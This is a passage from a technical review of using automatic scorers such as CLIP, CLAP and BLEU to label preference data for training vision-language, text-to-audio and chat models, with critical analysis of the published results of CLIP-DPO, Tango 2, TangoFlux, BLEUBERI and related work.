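| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 | 38.9 | 10.4 | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.0 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 80.5 | 88.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 clearly improved. The share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell by more than half, and its AMBER score rose by 6.1 points (the paper's text gives 7.8, which doesn't match its table). Coverage fell by about 6%, from 51.0 to 47.8. Wang and colleagues found that cutting descriptions short reduces both coverage and hallucinations, so some of the improvement could come from shorter descriptions. That probably isn't the main reason, since CHAIR halved while coverage fell only slightly.

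The results for MobileVLM-v2 are much weaker. The smallest model's AMBER score rose by about four points, but the whole gain came from the yes/no questions. Its descriptions got slightly worse on all three measures, and the share with a hallucination rose from 8.9% to 10.8%. The 3B model also hallucinated in more of its descriptions, though it covered more objects, and the 7B model's descriptions barely changed. These models hallucinated much less than LLaVA-1.5 to begin with, so their captions may have had fewer mistakes that CLIP can detect.

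Even for LLaVA-1.5, the questions account for two-thirds of the gain in the AMBER score. That gain is harder to attribute to the caption labels because the training data also contained 50,000 question pairs that Mistral had labelled. The paper's ablations vary the loss and the CLIP model but don't include a run without the question pairs.

LLaVA-1.5 also did worse on some other tasks. Its score fell from 58.2 to 56.4 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, and from 62.0 to 59.3 on GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate. The smallest MobileVLM-v2 model's TextVQA score fell further, from 52.1 to 47.8. The reduced number of text images may explain the TextVQA losses, although the two larger MobileVLM-v2 models lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Some scores rose, including LLaVA-1.5's on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but LLaVA-1.5's average over six benchmarks fell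 by about one point.

### What the comparison with HA-DPO can show

CLIP-DPO beat HA-DPO by 2.9 points on AMBER, but the methods differ in too many ways besides their annotators to conclude that CLIP is a better annotator than GPT-4.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built HA-DPO from 2,000 images in Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed human annotations. The model in training described each image, and GPT-4 compared the description with the annotations, found the hallucinations and wrote a corrected version. GPT-4 then rewrote both versions in the same style. Without this step, the model learned GPT-4's style as well as its corrections, and eventually repeated the same word or sentence over and over. The final dataset had about 16,000 pairs.

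GPT-4 therefore edited text with access to human notes, while CLIP chose between two captions. CLIP-DPO also had about 47 times as many pairs, from different images and caption writers. Zhao and colleagues used different settings from CLIP-DPO when they trained LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The comparison shows that a large dataset from free models can beat a small one from GPT-4. Finding out which annotator is better would require both to label the same caption pairs, and the same model to be trained on each set of labels.

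The HA-DPO result is also odd, because it implies that the model answered "no" to about 96% of the yes/no questions. The table in Ouali and colleagues gives an accuracy of 68.3%, a precision of 68.1% and a recall of 98.4%. If $n$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is "no", the model correctly answered "no" to $0.984n$ of all questions. Dividing by the precision gives the share it answered "no" to, $0.984n / 0.681 = 1.445n$. It therefore wrongly answered "no" to $0.461n$ of the questions and "yes" to $0.016n$. These errors add up to 31.7% of the questions, so $n$ is about 66% and $1.445n$ is about 96%.

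A program that always answered "no" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 66%, which gives an F1 of about 80. HA-DPO's F1 was 80.5, so nearly all of its gain on AMBER could come from a tendency to answer "no". Judging by its figures, CLIP-DPO answered "no" about 64% of the time, close to the correct share, so its gain is more convincing.

Other papers report quite different figures for HA-DPO. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives it a coverage of 49.7 and an AMBER score of 85.9, with hallucinations in 29.9% of descriptions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) gives a coverage of 49.8, with hallucinations in 30.9%. By these figures, CLIP-DPO still has the better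 AMBER score and far fewer hallucinations, but HA-DPO covers slightly more objects. The CLIP-DPO paper gives HA-DPO a coverage of only 33.6, far below CLIP-DPO's, which is probably not typical of the method.

### The choice of CLIP model

Ouali and colleagues also trained MobileVLM-v2 1.7B with labels from three other embedding models. The next table compares the results. "Classification" is the average accuracy over nine image datasets, and "general" is the average over the six benchmarks that include TextVQA and GQA.

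| Source of the labels | AMBER | Classification | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 81.4 | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI's CLIP) | 79.8 | 42.3 | 63.0 |
| ViT-H/14 (trained on LAION-2B) | 84.3 | 44.2 | 63.7 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| ViT-H/14 DFN | 85.3 | 43.7 | 63.8 |

The model did worse on AMBER after DPO training with labels from ViT-L/14 than it had without DPO. A developer who chose this well-known CLIP model because it was free and convenient would have paid for sampling and training and ended up with a model that hallucinated more or gave worse answers.

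The paper attributes the difference to the power of the scorer, but size alone can't explain it. SigLIP-L/16, which was trained with a different loss, is about as large as ViT-L/14 and did almost as well as the best model. One possible explanation is that MobileVLM-v2 uses a version of ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. If that encoder misses a detail, a closely related annotator will probably miss it too and be unable to correct the resulting mistake. The filters may also have contributed. Typical cosines differ between embedding models, so a threshold of 28 can keep good captions with one model and discard them with another.

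These figures need some caution because each scorer has only one result. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.3 with the best scorer's labels lowered the AMBER score by two points, so small differences between scorers mean little. The 5.5-point gap between ViT-L/14 and the best scorer is more likely to reflect a real difference.

A stronger embedding model isn't reliably better. Qiu and colleagues used scores from CLIP and a second model to weight pairs that already had labels. When they replaced ViT-L/14 with the much larger EVA-CLIP 8B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination rose from 28.0% to 31.8% with one choice of second model and fell from 31.4% to 25.5% with another. A developer should test several embedding models on a few hundred pairs with human labels before generating the full dataset.

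### Are the classification gains independent evidence?

The classification test measures whether a model's captions name the right kind of thing, such as a breed of dog or a type of car or flower. The model describes the main object in an image. SigLIP then turns the description and every possible class name into vectors, and the class name closest to the description counts as the model's answer. Ouali and colleagues chose SigLIP to avoid testing with a CLIP model similar to the one that labelled the data.

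LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 47.3%. The paper reports a baseline of 40.0%, but the nine results in its table average 41.5%. Its baselines for two MobileVLM-v2 models are also too low. The corrected gains are still large. MobileVLM-v2 7B, whose reported baseline is correct, improved from 41.6% to 54.5%.

SigLIP is a different model from CLIP, but it also learned to match images with texts from the web and probably shares CLIP's preference for specific names. In the scorer test, labels from SigLIP and from ViT-H/14 DFN produced models with nearly the same AMBER and classification results, which suggests that the two often agree on which caption is better. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) describes using two more closely related models to avoid circular evaluation, with one CLIP model building the training data and another size of CLIP evaluating the result.

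The test is independent in one respect, because people supplied the correct classes. A model can't score well just by writing in a style that SigLIP rates highly, since a caption that calls a beagle a pug still leads to the wrong answer. The gains are therefore good evidence that the captions name the main object more precisely.

Higher classification accuracy is poor evidence that a model hallucinates less. Training on labels from CLIP ViT-L/14 raised classification accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered the score on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark where higher is better. A model can learn to write "beagle" instead of "dog" and still describe a ball that isn't in the image. Human raters would need to compare captions from before and after training to show, without relying on embeddings, that the descriptions improved.

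### Later ways to label captions

Later work on the same problem has mostly used CLIP for other purposes or replaced it as the annotator. Qiu and colleagues keep the existing labels and use CLIP to estimate how easy each pair is. They convert the gap between the two CLIP scores to a number between 0 and 1, do the same with the gap between the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 assigns to the answers, and take a weighted average. They then multiply β for each pair by one plus this average, which stops the model from learning too much from easy pairs. Under ordinary DPO, 35.7% of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination. This fell to 31.9% when the method used CLIP alone and 28.0% when it used both models. CLIP was more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 at recognising the chosen answer in caption pairs, but less accurate in pairs of answers to questions. This use of CLIP is safer than labelling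 because a wrong score changes a pair's weight but doesn't reverse its label.

Compagnoni and colleagues label captions with an object detector, an older type of model that lists the objects in an image. The model being trained writes two answers to each prompt, and the chosen output is the one with the smaller proportion of mentioned objects missing from the detector's list. They drop pairs with equal proportions. Training LLaVA-1.5 on about 70,000 pairs gave it a CHAIR score of 3.8 on AMBER, with a coverage of 48.7 and hallucinations in 18.4% of descriptions. CLIP-DPO got similar results from more than ten times as many pairs. A lower β reduced the share of descriptions with hallucinations to 14.7%, but coverage fell to 46.6, so this method involves the same trade-off.

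The detector's labels are easier to interpret than CLIP scores. If it rejects a caption for mentioning a ball, a person can check whether there is a ball in the image, whereas a two-point difference between CLIP scores doesn't show what is wrong with a caption. But the detector recognises only the 80 types of object in COCO, a standard image dataset, and its labels ignore colours, actions and relations. It also labels captions by almost the same rule that AMBER uses to measure them, so CHAIR scores overstate the detector's quality more than CLIP's.

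Some papers still use AI judges. *PaMi-VDPO* (2025), on video hallucinations, uses GPT-4o to score answers, and keeps those above 4 out of 5 as chosen and those below 3 as rejected. *AVC-DPO* (2025), on video captions, uses an open judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with written principles. Like CLIP-DPO, it needs no paid API and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount. A judge of this size costs more to run than CLIP, but it can read long captions, and a developer can prompt it to penalise a wrong colour or an invented ball without rewarding a brand name.

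## Generated audio ranked by CLAP

A text-to-audio model turns a written description, such as "a dog barks and then a car starts", into a sound clip. When researchers began training these models on preference pairs, they had few ways to label them. Developers of language models could download reward models or check answers to maths problems automatically. Hung, Majumder and colleagues point out in *TANGOFLUX* (2024) that audio had neither option, and they considered the audio language models of the time too noisy to build pairs with. People had labelled clips for an earlier dataset, BATON, by marking whether each one matched its description, but listening takes time. CLAP was free and could compare each clip with the prompt itself, so nobody had to supply a recording of the right sound.

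Much the same research group, based in Singapore, built two systems this way in 2024: Tango 2 and then, in December, TangoFlux.

### How Tango 2 made its pairs

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024) started from Tango, an open model that generates an audio clip by removing noise in many small steps. They took captions from AudioCaps, a public collection of sound clips with one-sentence descriptions written by people, and built preference pairs in four ways.

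| How the two clips differ | Pairs kept | Average gap in CLAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Same caption, different numbers of steps (5 to 100) | 3,004 | 0.198 |
| Same caption, 50 steps each | 2,725 | 0.153 |
| One clip comes from an altered caption | 4,544 | 0.216 |
| One clip comes from a caption with altered timing or order | 4,752 | 0.191 |

In the first two rows, Tango made four clips from one caption. The clip with the highest CLAP score became the chosen output, and each of the other three became a rejected output.

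In the last two rows, GPT-4 wrote a wrong version of each caption, such as changing "People cheering and race cars racing by" to "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". The clip made from the true caption was always the chosen output. If CLAP scored the other clip higher, the pair was discarded, not relabelled. CLAP therefore decided the labels of only 5,729 pairs, or 38% of the total. The rest still depended on a paid language model, but only to write captions.

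Every pair also had to pass a set of thresholds under two CLAP checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model).

| Condition | 630k-audioset-best | 630k-best |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score of the chosen clip | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Minimum score of the rejected clip | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gap between the two | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

As in CLIP-DPO, the thresholds exclude near-ties and pairs in which both outputs are poor. The minimum score for the rejected clip also keeps it at least loosely related to the prompt. For 630k-audioset-best, the 0.45 minimum for the preferred clip is redundant, because the rejected clip must score at least 0.40 and the gap must be at least 0.05. The upper limit on the gap, which CLIP-DPO lacked, removes pairs whose rejected clip is so bad that the model would learn little from it. After filtering, 15,025 pairs met every condition under both checkpoints.

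### What agreement between two checkpoints can remove

Requiring agreement helps to the extent that the checkpoints make different mistakes. The table shows what happens as their errors overlap more, assuming each one ranks 70% of pairs correctly.

| Pairs that both get wrong | Pairs on which they agree | Correct labels among those |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
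| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 70% |

A second checkpoint can catch errors that come from chance in one training run or from sounds that only one of the two learned well, but not errors that both make for the same reason. Tango 2's checkpoints come from the same project and were trained with the same contrastive method on overlapping data, so we should expect them to share many errors.

Some CLAP checkpoints are poor at judging the order of events. *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested several on CompA, a benchmark with items such as a dog barking before a car starts and a car starting before a dog barks. To pass an item, a checkpoint has to pick the right clip for each of the two captions. Random scores would pass about 25% of the items, but two checkpoints that appear to be the ones used for Tango 2 passed only 6.5% and 9.3%. They did worse than chance because a scorer whose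 scores barely depend on order tends to favour the same clip under both captions, which is wrong for one of them. Agreement between two such scorers is almost no evidence that the events are in the right order.

Tango 2's altered-order pairs partly avoid this problem, because the caption determines the label. But Tango 2 kept a pair only if there was a clear gap in CLAP score, which a difference in order alone would rarely produce, so the pairs it kept probably differed in other ways too. Some of GPT-4's captions kept the order but changed a sound, for example by replacing a sewing machine with a blender. On a benchmark of timed sounds, the rate of ordering errors fell only from 0.882 to 0.870 after training.

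CLAP scores also don't measure sound quality directly. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), which describes a music generator, uses CLAP to score how well the music matches the text and adds a separate model to predict production quality. Adding a second CLAP checkpoint instead would still not measure quality directly.

### Did listeners prefer Tango 2?

Majumder and colleagues had at least four people rate each clip for 50 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. They also retrained the model on parts of the data, but collected no ratings for those versions. The Fréchet distance in the table measures how far the overall statistics of the generated clips are from those of real recordings, so lower is better.

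| Model | Fréchet distance | CLAP score | Sound quality | Relevance to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | 2.51 | 0.54 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| Tango 2, all pairs | 2.69 | 0.57 | 3.99 | 4.07 |
| Only pairs that CLAP labelled | 2.64 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Only pairs with altered captions | 2.47 | 0.56 | – | – |

Listeners heard an improvement, mostly in relevance, but it's less clear that CLAP's labels caused it. Training on only the pairs CLAP had labelled didn't change the CLAP score, while the altered captions alone produced two-thirds of the gain. The altered-caption set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. Before DPO, the researchers also trained the model for one ordinary pass on the chosen clips, and they don't report how much that contributed.

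The training took about 3.5 hours on two A100 GPUs, or $28 at the $4 per GPU-hour used earlier.

### TangoFlux relabels its own output

TangoFlux drops GPT-4 from the labelling and relies on CLAP alone. Hung and colleagues call the procedure CLAP-Ranked Preference Optimization (CRPO). It starts from a model with 515 million parameters, TangoFlux-base, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts at random from the 45,000 AudioCaps training captions.
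2. Generate five clips for each prompt with the current model.
3. Score each clip by the cosine similarity between its CLAP vector and the prompt's.
4. Mark the highest-scoring clip as chosen and the lowest as rejected, which gives 20,000 pairs.
5. Train on the pairs for eight epochs, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

The procedure uses one checkpoint and sets no minimum score or score gap. The best and worst of five clips usually differ somewhat in score, but if all five are bad, the least bad one still becomes the chosen output.

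The loss needs a small change from the DPO formula given earlier, because this kind of model doesn't readily provide the probability of a clip. It learns to predict the direction from noise to a finished clip, and its squared prediction error $e_\theta(x)$ can take the place of a probability. With $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the error of the frozen copy, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x_l) - h(x_w)]\big) + e_\theta(x_w), \qquad h(x) = e_\theta(x) - e_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

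averaged over random noise levels. The first term falls whenever the error on the rejected clip grows relative to the error on the chosen one. This can happen while the model gets worse at both. If the error rises by 0.1 on the chosen clip and 0.3 on the rejected clip, the first term improves. The added $e_\theta(x_w)$ penalises that outcome. In the experiments both errors still rose from round to round, but more slowly than without the added term, and the CLAP score ended higher.

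### Fresh pairs against reused pairs

Hung and colleagues ran five rounds of training in two ways, either generating and labelling new clips each round or reusing the original pairs. They also used a classifier to measure how closely the kinds of sound in the generated clips matched those in real recordings. With reused pairs, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and then fell, and by the fifth round both measures were worse than after the first. With new pairs, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round and the classifier measure kept improving.

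Hung and colleagues suspect over-optimisation. Each round uses the latest model as the new reference, so the reference doesn't keep the model close to where it started, and repeated training on the same pairs keeps pushing it in the same direction. New clips also show the current model's mistakes rather than ones it has stopped making.

A cheap automatic annotator matters most when relabelling happens this often. Each round produces 100,000 ten-second clips. One person would need 278 hours just to hear them once, and about 1,400 hours for all five rounds.

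The researchers also compared one round of their own pairs with one round on two fixed datasets. "Classifier divergence" is the classifier measure described above, and lower is better.

| Training after TangoFlux-base | Fréchet distance | Classifier divergence | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 1.22 | 0.431 |
| BATON (labelled by people) | 80.5 | 1.20 | 0.437 |
| Tango 2's pairs | 80.0 | 1.20 | 0.448 |
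| CRPO, one round | 79.1 | 1.18 | 0.453 |
| CRPO, five rounds | 75.1 | 1.15 | 0.480 |

These results don't show that CLAP labels are better than human ones. CRPO's lead over BATON is largest on the CLAP score, which favours data that CLAP labelled (the test used a different but closely related checkpoint). On the other two measures, the differences after one round are small. BATON's clips also came from another model, while CRPO's came from the model being trained. The table is stronger evidence for generating fresh data each round than for labelling it with CLAP.

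### What listeners heard in TangoFlux

In the listening test, four systems generated clips from 50 difficult prompts, each describing several sounds, and at least four people rated each clip. Hung and colleagues converted the ratings to standard deviations above or below each listener's average. TangoFlux scored 0.69 for relevance and 0.25 for sound quality, compared with 0.16 and −0.02 for Tango 2. TangoFlux's average rank for relevance was 1.1 out of 4.

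Listeners clearly liked the finished system, but they did not rate TangoFlux-base, so the gain in CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480 has no matching human result. TangoFlux has a different architecture and training data from Tango 2, and its Fréchet distance was 80 before any preference training, compared with 108 for Tango 2. Some of the listeners' preference must therefore come from the base model, but the test can't show how much.

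Later work gives a reason to be careful about relying on CLAP alone. In *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of TangoFlux further with CLAP as the only reward. The CLAP score rose from 0.546 to 0.565, but Fréchet distance worsened from 162 to 172 and classifier divergence from 1.03 to 1.06. When they rewarded all three measures together, all three improved. They didn't have people rate the audio either, so it isn't certain that the CLAP-only version sounded worse.

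### How often CLAP agrees with people

*Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto et al., 2025) compared CLAP scores with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 clips matched their descriptions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.280 for the CLAP model from LAION, the project behind Tango 2's checkpoints, and 0.278 for Microsoft's. The ratings came from the *RELATE* dataset (Kanamori, Okamoto et al., 2025). Its own paper reports 0.351 for LAION's model and 0.181 for Microsoft's on a smaller test set, after stricter screening of listeners. With LAION's model, the correlation was 0.438 for animal sounds but only 0.186 for music.

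The correlation was also low for clips from Tango 2, at 0.144. Most of this weakness was there before the CLAP-based training, since clips from the original Tango had a correlation of 0.178. The training may explain the rest, because once a model has learned what CLAP rewards, its clips differ mainly in ways that CLAP misses.

These correlations mix clips from different prompts, whereas an annotator only compares clips within a prompt. Kuan and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of clips for the same prompt. The RELATE pairs are fairly easy because the two ratings had to differ by more than two points out of ten. Each BATON pair has one clip that people accepted and one they rejected.

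| Annotator | RELATE | BATON, two sounds | BATON, three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, "630k-AS" | 75.2% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| CLAP, "630k-best" | 71.0% | 69.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, probability of "yes" | 77.6% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, prompted to choose | 61.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% |

CLAP is usable as an annotator for simple prompts but poor for complicated ones. By the earlier formula, replacing one correctly labelled pair takes about 18 pairs when 61.9% of the labels are correct and about 8 when 67.8% are. It takes 44 at 57.5%, the accuracy of what is probably TangoFlux's checkpoint. TangoFlux's pairs are probably easier to label than these, because each consists of the best and worst of five clips.

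Qwen2.5-Omni is an open language model that accepts audio, and the table shows that the way of getting a score out of it matters a great deal. Prompted to pick the better clip, it did little better than a coin on BATON. Kuan and colleagues got much better results by asking about one clip at a time whether it contains the sounds in the description, and computing

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

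from the model's probabilities for the two answers.

In this study, a developer who paid for a judge would have got worse labels than the free CLAP model provides. When prompted for a rating, GPT-4's audio version had a rank correlation of 0.347 with the RELATE ratings and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.388, while the best CLAP checkpoint had 0.432. The gap was wider on another set of ratings, where GPT-4 had 0.186, Gemini 0.293 and CLAP 0.477. Kuan and colleagues couldn't apply the yes/no method to the paid models because they couldn't access those models' probabilities. Newer paid models may well do better.

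### Training CLAP on listeners' ratings

One remedy is to adjust the embedding model with human ratings. Takano and colleagues did this with only 1,925 rated clips, and the correlation rose from 0.280 to 0.457. For Tango 2's clips it rose from 0.144 to 0.310.

Takano and Yoshida (2026), in *SPO-CLAPSCORE*, went further with a larger dataset of 7,500 training clips, each rated from 0 to 10 by four listeners. They dealt with two problems in the ratings. Some listeners were erratic. One clip received 0, 8, 9 and 10, and the single 0 pulled its average down to 6.75. The researchers excluded any listener for whom more than 20% of scores were over five points away from everyone else's score for the same clip. Listeners also use the scale differently, so the researchers converted each score $x$ to

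$$x_{\text{SPO}} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that listener's scores. A 7 from someone who averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1 becomes −1. The same 7 from someone who averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2 becomes 1.5.

The final scorer averages 18 models, each of which still computes a cosine between an audio vector and a text vector. It reached a rank correlation of 0.614 on the test clips and came sixth in a public competition. The competition's baseline reached 0.335, but it was a different kind of predictor, so the gap doesn't measure the gain over ordinary CLAP. Standardising the scores helped, but a single model without it reached 0.541 on the validation clips, so most of the benefit probably comes from having human ratings at all.

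This requires 30,000 ratings once, after which each label is again almost free. Takano and Yoshida tested it only as a scorer, and whether it would train a better generator is still unknown.

### Replacing CLAP with an audio language model

*Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLAP with Qwen2.5-Omni and the yes/no score. The model is open and only has to produce one token per clip, so labelling is still cheap. *Resonate* also replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method without preference pairs. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 clips, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

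They trained the same generator with each annotator. They evaluated the results using the yes/no score from a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, and the CLAP score from Microsoft's CLAP. A separate model predicted production quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Annotator | CLAP score | Yes/no score | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.923 |
| CLAP | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.063 |
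| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.064 |

Training on CLAP's rankings achieved 70% of the gain in the yes/no score that training on Qwen2.5-Omni's did, and the same production quality. Qwen2.5-Omni's lead is on the yes/no score, which its own successor assigns, just as CLAP's small lead is on the CLAP score. The training method made a bigger difference than the annotator. The yes/no score was 0.676 with DPO and 0.737 with GRPO.

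Ten audio experts rated a small sample of clips on a five-point scale. The original generator scored 3.37 for relevance and 3.44 for sound quality, the version trained with Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.83 and 3.86, and TangoFlux scored 3.66 and 3.51. The experts didn't rate the version trained with CLAP, so the improvement could come more from GRPO than from the new annotator.

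## Text answers scored against a reference answer

A chatbot's answer, unlike a caption or a sound clip, usually has no ready-made reference, so someone has to write one first. One of the crudest similarity measures, which doesn't use embeddings, picks the answer people prefer almost as often as a large reward model does. This is surprising because two good answers to an open-ended question can look quite different, so similarity to a single reference seems a poor way to judge them.

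### Counting shared phrases

BLEU is a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used it to choose between chatbots' answers. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)$$

where $p_n$ is the proportion of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the number of words in the answer, and $r$ is the number in the reference. The factor BP, the "brevity penalty", lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference. With several references, a phrase counts if it occurs in any of them.

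Suppose the reference answer to the question about the sky is "air scatters blue light more strongly than red".

| Answer | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| air scatters blue light more than red | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| air scatters red light more strongly than blue | 8/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.44 |
| short wavelengths bounce off gas molecules more | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0.87 | 0 |

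The answer with the colours swapped is false, but it scores far above the true answer about wavelengths. Chang and colleagues smooth the counts so that one missing phrase length doesn't reduce the score to zero, but the order would stay the same. An embedding model would probably rate the answer about wavelengths higher, because short wavelengths and blue light are related in meaning, but it might not detect the swapped colours.

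### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues took about 900 of these votes from a public dataset, leaving out ties and very short or very long texts. Nine language models wrote reference answers to the same questions. The researchers then checked how often the visitor had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score. For comparison, they tested two open reward models, which need no reference, and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

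| Annotator | Who wrote the reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | – | 65.1% |
| BLEU | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU | Five models together | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | – | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | – | 77.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put BLEU even closer to it. Picking the longer answer gets 65.1%, so BLEU improves on that by about nine points and the smaller reward model by nearly twelve.

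How often BLEU agreed with people depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With references from the tiny Qwen model, BLEU did worse than the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top-ranked chatbot on the Arena when Chang and colleagues collected their references, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. BLEU agreed with people less often when the lengths differed more (a correlation of −0.78). Most phrases in a very long reference appear in neither answer, so the matches give little information about which answer is better.

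Embeddings had no clear advantage here. With a single Claude reference, BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, agreed with people about as often as BLEU did. This suggests that most of the information about quality came from the reference, and that counting matching words was enough to tell which of two answers was more like it. In one example, the winning answer and the reference both had headings for English and Ukrainian, which the user had asked for, and both gave the correct figure of 6.1 billion for the world's population in 2000.

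The pairs were also fairly easy to judge. Each vote compared two different models, and chatbots varied widely in quality in 2023, when the dataset appeared. An annotator for DPO often has to choose between two answers from the same model, which tend to be much more alike.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues then trained language models with BLEU as the only reward, using GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that *Resonate* applied to audio. Each model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers' BLEU scores replaced an annotator's choices.

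The prompts came from Tulu 3, a public collection that includes a reference answer for each one. The researchers started with a pool of 50,000, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They compared the result with GRPO using the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference answers. The table gives average scores on four chatbot benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

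| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The models clearly learned from the BLEU rewards, because random rewards gave little or no improvement. Compared with the reward model, BLEU did slightly worse for Qwen2.5 7B, fell further behind for the 3B model, and did slightly better for Llama.

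Sampling eight answers per prompt and scoring them with BLEU gave no improvement on these benchmarks over fine-tuning on the reference answers for the same number of steps. The fine-tuned models beat the BLEU-trained models by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 points for Qwen2.5 3B, and matched them for Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, since they optimise different things. Still, a developer who already has good reference answers should try training on them directly before using them to score sampled answers.

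The researchers also ran GRPO with BERTScore as the reward, using only the 1,000 hardest prompts and five references for each. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 44.2, the same as with BLEU and five references, so comparing embeddings instead of exact words again made no measurable difference.

Choosing hard prompts mattered much more. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 33.4 after training on the 1,000 easiest, which was slightly below its score before training. The easiest prompts were those where the model's answers already resembled the references, so it had little left to learn from the reward.

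Two people compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model trained with BLEU and one from the model trained with the reward model. The first rated the BLEU model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5%, and so preferred the other model's answer in 47.5%. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't seen the outputs before and didn't know which model wrote which. Their agreement with each other was only fair. The test makes it unlikely that BLEU produced much worse answers, but it's too small to show that the two models are equally good.

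An automatic check of factual claims gave more encouraging results. It breaks an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and combines the share of claims that the results support with the number of supported claims. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than the model trained with the reward model on two sets of questions (89.0 against 87.0, and 54.2 against 50.5) and slightly lower on a third (60.5 against 60.7). This fits the way BLEU works, because it rewards matching the reference's wording, and correct names and numbers are among the few things a good answer must repeat word for word.

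### What the references cost

BLEU costs almost nothing to run. At the speed Chang and colleagues measured, it would take about eight minutes to score the 600,000 answers in the labelling round priced earlier. The main expense is the references. A little under half of the Tulu 3 references in their pool were written by people, and the rest came from models such as ChatGPT. For a separate experiment, the researchers bought new references for all 50,000 prompts, which cost $237 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $92 from OpenAI's o4-mini and $23 from DeepSeek V3.

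The earlier labelling round used 100,000 prompts, so we can double these figures and add the cost of the annotator.

| Source of the labels | References | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reference, small embedding model | $474 | $4 | $478 |
| DeepSeek reference, 8-billion-parameter embedding model | $46 | $56 | $102 |
| DeepSeek reference, small embedding model | $46 | $4 | $50 |
| Open judge (gpt-oss-120b) | – | $104 | $104 |
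| Open reward model, 8 billion parameters | – | $26 | $26 |

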